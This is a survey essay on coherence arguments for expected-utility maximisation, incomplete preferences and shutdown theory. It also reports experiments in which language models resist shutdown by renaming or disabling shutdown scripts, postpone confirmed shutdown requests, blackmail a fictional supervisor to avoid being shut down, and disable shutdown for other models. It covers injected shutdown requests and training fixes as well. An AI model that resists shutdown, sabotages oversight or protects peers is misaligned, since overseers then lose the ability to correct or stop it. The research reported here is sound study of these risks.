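The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case she gains prestige for only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She has now lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, so the dean can repeat the trades.

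Omohundro and Yudkowsky generalised from such cases to machines. The argument has three steps:

1. Unless an agent acts as though it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to end up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had.
2. A sufficiently capable machine will avoid such losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable machine will act as though it were maximising expected utility.

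A professor who knows the dean's whole plan can escape it. She sees that she would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would lead her from C back to A with less money. She refuses the second swap and keeps C, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to A.

Gustafsson therefore has the exploiter ask for the money first. Suppose the dean offers to leave her with A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, he will offer C. She knows she would accept C at the last stage, so at the second stage she would be choosing between B and C and would take B. Her first choice is then between B and A minus $20. She prefers A minus $20, so she pays for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Foresight does not help her, because the problem is that her preferences are cyclic.

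### Two things an agent cannot rank

Thornley accepts that money pumps exist but denies that any theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and the theorems that are about losses are narrower. For instance, someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents either way. This is a reason to have consistent beliefs, but it doesn't restrict what anyone may want. The complete class theorem, which links avoiding losses to maximising expected utility, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

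Completeness is the weak point, because an agent may have a *preferential gap* between two options, as between long and short lives in Thornley's shutdown design. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes such a gap from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, an extra dollar in one pot will make her prefer it. But if she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer the egg.

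Suppose she owns the egg and $100, and someone offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no preference against this, so she may accept. The same person then offers her the egg, without the $100, for the album. If she accepts that too, she ends up with the egg she started with and is $100 poorer. But her preferences don't require her to accept both offers. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the egg and $100, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

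He proves that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her preferences are transitive and she knows in advance what offers are coming:

1. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z.
2. The rule tells her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y.
3. But then Z would also be worse than X, so both remaining options would be worse than X.
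4. She would have foreseen this and taken X in the first place.

Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. This conflicts with the rule, because it implies that the egg and $100 she gave up earlier should no longer count. Philosophers can reasonably argue about whether rationality requires this, but the principle is a weak prediction about machines, because engineers can easily build a machine that remembers what it turned down.

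But the rule requires foresight. When a machine meets an unexpected choice, every option may be worse than something it gave up earlier, and then the rule gives no guidance. Thornley answers that any resulting loss reflects the machine's ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences. That is true, but real machines will often meet choices they did not foresee, so they may still face some pressure to fill the gaps in their preferences.

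Yudkowsky's 2017 *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes a point that survives most of these objections: any consistent ordering of pizza toppings keeps an agent from paying to go round in circles, and the argument does not favour one ordering over another. The case against cycles does not depend on completeness. But Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms do, and for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and the same penny to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller. Benavoli and colleagues' dictionary-style ranking of obedience over the task violates continuity in this way, and its designers might well find that acceptable.

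### What a machine gains by being consistent

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales against the second step of the argument. Bales argues that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. The second step still looks safer than the first, because engineers want capable machines and a machine that throws away money seems incapable.

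The benefits of consistent preferences are limited because an inconsistency does no harm until someone finds it and can make the right series of offers. The dean needed three contracts and detailed knowledge of the professor's tastes. Most people who cheat others use false information, threats or superior knowledge of a market, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Company boards commonly decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as the household's votes on cleaning, cooking and gardening, yet many prosper.

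Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into something else. A machine that trades shares might gain more from studying companies than from checking millions of its own preferences against one another.

Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in *any* possible situation, however unlikely, because rationality should not depend on luck. But a forecast about machines has to consider how likely those situations are. The most plausible version of the second step is therefore that training and competition will push machines towards consistency where inconsistency seriously hurts their performance. A trading system will probably not keep paying to swap shares only to end up with the ones it started with, but it may have no settled preference between outcomes it never encounters.

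### Why every machine maximises something

We may also learn very little from the conclusion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives it a point for every twitch and nothing for any other action. An observer who assigns it this function is treating it like Armstrong and Mindermann's "perfectly rational" dieter, who wants exactly what she does.

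Even the professor can be described as maximising utility if her utility depends on the order in which she holds the contracts. So we can't infer that a machine will resist shutdown or gather resources just because it maximises expected utility, since the twitching robot also maximises it and does neither.

Defenders have to limit what the utility function may refer to. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. On his view, "contract A" and "contract A when I could have kept it for free" are the same outcome, so the professor cannot justify the choice by distinguishing them. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assigns value only to the state of the world at a final time. Some behaviour then fits only utility functions that assign the same value to the outcomes concerned. For example, a delivery robot cannot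 strictly prefer the depot or the door if it ends at the depot when it could have reached the door, and at the door when it could have stayed at the depot.

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez grants Shah's logic but argues that a system *worth* modelling as a maximiser will seem goal-directed. This is plausible, because the twitching robot's utility function is a list of its movements and so doesn't help anyone predict them. The goal of winning describes a chess program much more briefly than a list of its moves would, and it lets us predict that the program will probably beat us even when we can't predict how. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that machines are pushed towards having goals, without claiming to prove that they must have them.

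Both replies depend on the machine having preferences about results in the world, which the axioms do not guarantee. There is good reason to expect such preferences in many machines, because companies pay for results and training that rewards results will weed out a robot that wastes energy going in circles. But these reasons concern how people build machines, and they would support much the same worries if nobody had proved the theorem.

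### When a person's values have no common scale

Even if machines don't need utility functions, designers might still want to give them one that describes a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a function exists for most people. They describe someone who can either stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two options. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

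They also object that a person's preferences derive from more basic values. Saying that someone prefers one film to another leaves out whether she finds it funnier, more beautiful or more honest, and those reasons would help a machine predict her opinion of a third film. In their model, a person judges the options by several standards, weighs these standards against one another as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may depend on the situation and may leave some options unranked.

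Reward functions are also limited because they score each state separately. Unless the robot's designers include promises in the state, a parcel at the customer's door on Tuesday gets the same score whether or not the company promised Tuesday delivery, so the robot cannot value keeping the promise. Utility functions over whole histories avoid this problem, but they allow many more explanations of a person's behaviour, including Shah's trivial one.

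To narrow down the explanations, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time and attention. A machine would then learn more about the dieter from an hour spent planning her meals than from two seconds in front of a cake. They think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If so, it works by adding an assumption about which choices count as mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommended. The assumption could still mislead a machine about someone who deliberates at length but badly.

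In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) raises a similar doubt about assistance games. The robot in such a game is unsure which utility function the person has, but it cannot doubt that she has one, because every possibility it considers is a utility function.

Suppose an extra $100 a year in one country would not help the emigrant decide between the two. A robot that sees her lean each way equally often may conclude that she values the countries equally, and so choose the one with the extra $100. Or it may think that staying is equally likely to be 10 units better or 10 units worse. The average difference is still zero, so if the robot has to choose, it will again pick the country with the extra $100. If it can ask her instead, it may keep asking for an answer that she does not have.

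A designer could widen the set of possibilities to include people with preferential gaps, for example by describing a person with several utility functions and counting only the preferences that all the functions share. The robot could then be uncertain whether the person has a single utility function. But the game scores both players by one number, and several functions would produce several numbers, so the proofs about teaching and deference would need a new rule for what counts as doing well. Spizzirri is right about assistance games as researchers have defined them, but not necessarily about all possible versions.

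He argues more broadly that any fixed statement of values will fail as machines become more capable, for three reasons that make one another worse. First, facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. Third, a widely used machine changes the world its makers had in mind when they wrote the statement. For example, a rule that an assistant must obtain consent may work until users become so attached to the assistant that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Retraining the machine on new data does not solve the problem, because it only replaces one fixed statement with a newer one.

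Spizzirri acknowledges that he has not proved that every fixed statement of values must fail, and that nobody knows whether his alternative, a machine whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, is achievable. His treatment of incomparable values seems too strict. He argues that a machine must eventually act, and that if it picks arbitrarily between two incomparable options, it is no longer aligned with anyone's values. But if the emigrant has no preference between the countries, an arbitrary choice does not go against her values. The danger is instead that the machine will make the same choice for millions of people, or will choose for her when she wanted to decide herself.

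### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a machine with standards suited to its role, rather than with preferences. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. A narrow system would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Within one role, people are often willing to weigh their values against one another, so a utility function may work there even if none describes their whole lives.

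A general assistant moves between many tasks. If it earns 10 points for a finished limerick and 4 for a repaired program, and adds up its points over the day, it has a reason to talk a programmer into asking for limericks. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley's work on shutdown and propose that the assistant should have preferences between ways of doing the same sequence of tasks, but none between different sequences. They say it is unclear how engineers could build this in at scale.

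Agreed standards also conflict. Spizzirri remarks that an instruction to be helpful and harmless doesn't resolve the conflict between the two, which arises every day when somebody asks for dangerous help. Any group that negotiates the standards must also choose a voting rule again. But basing standards on roles does narrow the question, because people who disagree about the good life may still agree that a tax assistant should not lie to its client.

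### An agent inside its world

The models also simplify by placing the agent outside its environment and letting it compute without limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay from MIRI, examines these two simplifications together. It compares someone playing a video game with someone acting in the real world. The player sees a screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can damage his brain. The person in the real world is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can change how she thinks, and she is too small to hold a full model of it in her head.

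Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in the theory of AI, is outside its environment, like the player of a game. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, a calculation that no computer can finish, and it is not part of any of them. The smaller models in this field also separate the agent from its environment. In the off-switch game, for example, disabling the switch is one of the robot's three possible moves, and nothing that happens to its hardware can change its beliefs or goal.

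Even the expected utility of an action becomes hard to define when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose a machine can take $5 or $10, and decides by looking for proofs about its own program. If it will take the $5, then the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. If the machine finds a proof of this sentence, it will take the $5, which makes the sentence true. To avoid this, the machine would need a sound way to work out what would follow from an action it won't take, and the formula for expected utility assumes it already has one.

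Limited computation is a problem even for an agent that is not part of the world it acts on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers road networks that allow a short enough round trip through every town. With twenty towns, there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips, so finding out which of two networks she prefers could take a great deal of computation. They also cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can satisfy the axioms and maximise its utility in a practical amount of time. Such an agent can maximise its utility only approximately, or it can satisfy the axioms but end up far from what it originally wanted.

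Approximation would matter in the off-switch game. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan gains only 0.05 by waiting for a person who never errs. The proof that it waits is correct, but a robot whose estimates are off by 0.1 might not wait.

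## How far the formal results apply to trained language models

The formal models discussed so far contain an objective, such as a table of rewards, that someone wrote down or that the machine represents. Developers of language models, by contrast, train a model to predict text, then adjust it with examples of good answers and with rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly. They don't write down its goals, and nobody can reliably read them off its parameters.

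The theorems on proxies apply to the reward used in training, because the training algorithm adjusts the model to increase it, but they do not automatically apply to the finished model. If raters prefer confident answers, for example, training will make the model answer confidently, but the model may have learned only that style and have no goal of getting high ratings.

### Machines that understand what people mean

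The delivery robot ended up in the ditch because its makers forgot to assign the ditch a negative value. A language model that plans deliveries already has the information that parcels should not end up in ditches, so nobody needs to specify it. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this makes a disaster much less likely for *language agents*, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and act. Such an agent's goal is a sentence in ordinary language, stored where people can read it.

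They expect the design to help with three problems:

- **Reward misspecification**, where the stated reward leaves out something that matters.
- **Goal misgeneralisation**, where a machine learns the wrong goal from its training, as the CoinRun agent did.
- **Uninterpretability**, where people cannot tell what a machine is trying to do.

Thorstad applies a similar idea to shutdown. He argues that trained systems do well by learning concepts, such as theft and danger, that carry over to new cases. A system could likewise learn that it should honour shutdown requests, and it would be more likely to honour an urgent request that came with good reasons.

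The usual reply is that a machine can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) lists among its main claims that a superintelligent machine is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, an older page on the forum LessWrong, argues that nothing inside a program checks what its programmer meant, so a machine will care about the programmer's wishes only if someone has made it care. According to this argument, no realistic series of updates to Google Maps would produce both an accurate model of its users and a goal of giving them what they want.

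Half of that argument is out of date, because language models acquired a detailed picture of what people mean as a by-product of predicting text. The other half still holds, because a system can understand someone's wishes without having the goal of satisfying them. Armstrong describes a machine served by an oracle that knows every moral truth, but the machine never queries it about morality. His construction shows only that such a machine is possible. Developers can reward a language model for acting on what it understands, and whether this gives it the right goal depends on how training works.

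Partial success at alignment might also be worth very little. Suppose a machine divides the world's resources between people, who get a share *y*, and something strange that it also values, which gets the remaining share, *x*. If its utility is 0.99x + 0.01y, it gives people nothing, because each unit adds more utility when spent on the strange thing. If its utility is 0.99 log x + 0.01 log y, so that each further unit counts for less, it gives people 1%. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against counting on that 1%, because people would get it only if the machine cared about them in precisely the right way. A machine that cared about something merely similar to people might spend the 1% on animatronic dolls, to use Soares's example.

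Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that strange motives would be a problem in a machine that pursued long-term results as hard as it could. He thinks developers should aim instead for a machine that follows instructions safely. Most importantly, it should reject opportunities to go rogue, as an honest person rejects an opportunity to steal. Its motives for refusing need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

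Several theorems would not cover a machine that refuses a type of action whatever the action would achieve, because it is not maximising a score for outcomes. But such a machine might find ways around its own refusals, which is an old difficulty. Omohundro's machine with a revulsion against editing its own code could build a second machine to do the editing, and Carlsmith accepts that a machine with any long-term goals might look for the nearest strategy its refusals do not cover. He adds that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that relying on them in machines smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous". He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe.

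### A maths quiz with a shutdown script

Language models sometimes resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

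An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already investigated an earlier report of this behaviour from the research group Palisade. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The team counted the model as complying only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

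| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

Saving its work or handing in its answers early counted as a failure, as did sabotaging the script, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the script in the other 93% of runs. But when the model had a warning and still failed to comply, it sometimes tried to rename the script or remove the permission to run it. In its written reasoning in those runs, it mentioned needing to finish the maths or save its progress. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

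The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. This is convincing, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require a survival drive. His chess robot resists shutdown because it could then play no more chess, and Gemini's stated reason was that it could solve no more problems. A critic made much the same point in the comments, and added that present models may give more weight to following instructions than to the benefits of staying on. One of the investigators replied that a model protecting its current task is different from one that has learned in training to preserve itself in general, and that the experiment is not evidence of the general tendency.

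Thornley's First Theorem fits these models poorly because its agent has a fixed preference about what happens with and without a press of the button, while the models' behaviour depends heavily on their instructions. Gemini's behaviour changed with a sentence in the prompt. That is closer to what Benavoli and colleagues say a safe machine needs, which is a preference about shutdown that depends on the person's instruction. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a model that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure.

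The goal of finishing a task may not explain every case in which a model resists shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that attempts at self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. However, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models protected other models from shutdown without such prompting. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had a history of good relations with.

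### When a model cannot tell who is asking

The off-switch game assumes that the robot knows when the person has pressed the switch. A language model receives a shutdown request as text, so anyone who can add text to its input can write one. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of programming work and giving each model a tool to check whether the request came from its authorised operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for 63,000 tests in total.

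Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, where compliance was lowest. A smaller number of tests were run without the checking tool. Shutdown requests were also hidden in files and other data that the models read while working, and the right response to these is to carry on.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
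|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the sender, a model that readily obeys its operator tends to obey a stranger too. Some of the apparent resistance is therefore caution. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of the responses that failed to comply described the request as suspicious, and 22% put the task first. But in recordings of real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably harmless, because in 19% of all failures in the recordings the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Kimi K3, however, once confirmed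 that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. It had evidently understood the request, so cases like this support the view that understanding is not enough.

These rates are far below the 90% or more that Krakovna and Kramar's example would suggest. This counts against their assumption that training picks a goal at random, but not against the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns situations unlike those in training, and developers train these models extensively to follow instructions.

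### Teaching a model why

In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails which implied that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find and remove the cause. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when it had tools and acted on its own in a test, it fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave, probably including science fiction. As they expected, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

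Researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
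| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data are the most interesting because they contain no situation in which the AI itself is tempted. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

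Training Claude to give advice also changed how it used tools, which would not have happened if every goal that fitted the training data were equally likely. The results therefore support Thorstad's view that what a model learns can carry over to new cases. They also include a clear example of a proxy that stopped being a good measure, since training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but improved behaviour in broader audits much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

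Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they do not fully understand why the methods work. The trained models also gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", a sign that they had not completely taken on the character. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models and say the methods might work less well as models become more capable. Developers with different models and training systems might also get different results.

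### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Most of the formal proposals give a machine a goal and leave open how training would produce it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start with the training. They want a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It could still predict what agents will do and what would follow from its own answers, but it would have no preference about the result. Their informal argument runs as follows:

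1. Training a model to imitate people's writing may also teach it people's drives, and rewarding answers for pleasing raters teaches it to influence raters.
2. A system that learns to explain a fixed set of data, and never receives a reward for what its answers bring about, has neither of these sources of hidden goals.
3. To cause a serious harm, it would have to make many wrong safety judgements that all served the same plan.
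4. Among all the predictors with about the same accuracy, very few make that particular pattern of mistakes.
5. Nothing in the training points towards those few.
6. So training is unlikely to produce one of them.

To prevent imitation, the designers would label ordinary text as something that someone said. An article calling a drug safe would enter the data as "the author wrote that the drug is safe". The predictor would treat "the drug is safe" as a separate statement and have to estimate its probability. A user who asks about the drug would get that estimate rather than a guess at what people would say.

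A separate program, the guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The increase is measured in log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability *p*. A rise from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm is an increase of about 0.7. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering.

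For the theorem, they sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss, a measure of how far a predictor is from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band. Then, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

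The proof is short:

1. The probability is a sum over the bands. Each term is the chance that training has reached that band, multiplied by the share of dangerous predictors there.
2. Each share is at most C times what it was before training, so it is at most C × R.
3. The chances of being in the various bands add up to 1, so the sum is at most C × R.

Training makes accurate predictors enormously more common. Comparing predictors within bands of similar accuracy removes this effect, so C measures only how much training favours dangerous predictors over similarly accurate safe ones. If R is one in a billion, the probability of danger is at most one in a million when C is 1,000 and at most 10% when C is 100 million. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on reasons to think that C and R are small.

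To illustrate R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million underrates slow psychological manipulation in general, those predictors could make all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be closer to one in a million.

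The case for a small C rests on *consequence-invariance*, which means that swapping possible futures that are indistinguishable under the starting beliefs would not change how training goes. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor's published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this property cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull it exerts towards +5 must have a mirror image towards −5. But it can steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The property therefore rules out only some hidden goals, even in a very simple world. Training that has this property can also produce a predictor that lacks it.

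The paper acknowledges several limits. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the predictor or several predictors interacting. It measures harm by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the data, so it does not count a danger that the data do not reveal. Designers must still specify the harm and show separately that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to a disaster. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

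Krakovna and Kramar count goals that fit the training data and find that most favour avoiding shutdown. Bengio and colleagues count predictors with similar losses and expect very few to be dangerous. They reach opposite conclusions partly because they count different things, but both have to assume that training does not strongly favour some of these goals or predictors over others. The experiments with Claude suggest that such assumptions need testing for each method, since data that looked equally virtuous led to misbehaviour in 1% to 19% of cases.

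### Abstract superintelligence and present models

Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, asks whether researchers go back and forth between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models "a bit too easily". This concern applies to the shutdown experiments, where neither Grok 4's behaviour nor Gemini's perfect scores settles whether Omohundro was right. A maths quiz gives a model no chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the situation in which Tarsney expects the theory to predict best.

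Success with present models may not carry over to superintelligent machines either. Kutasov and colleagues could improve Claude's answers because people and other models can recognise a good answer to an ethical question. Conitzer compares asking people for feedback on a superintelligent machine's decisions to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner, but that does not help anyone choose the country.

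Some theorems avoid the problem because they assume nothing about a machine's goals. Conitzer describes one that he proved with Ida Mattsson and others, which applies to today's chatbots and would apply equally to a superintelligence. Someone who wants to make a coworker unhappy might ask an assistant for strategies, and so might someone who suspects a coworker of planning this and wants to be prepared. If the assistant's advice does not depend on who receives it, it cannot help the well-meaning person as much as possible without also helping the malicious one as much as possible.
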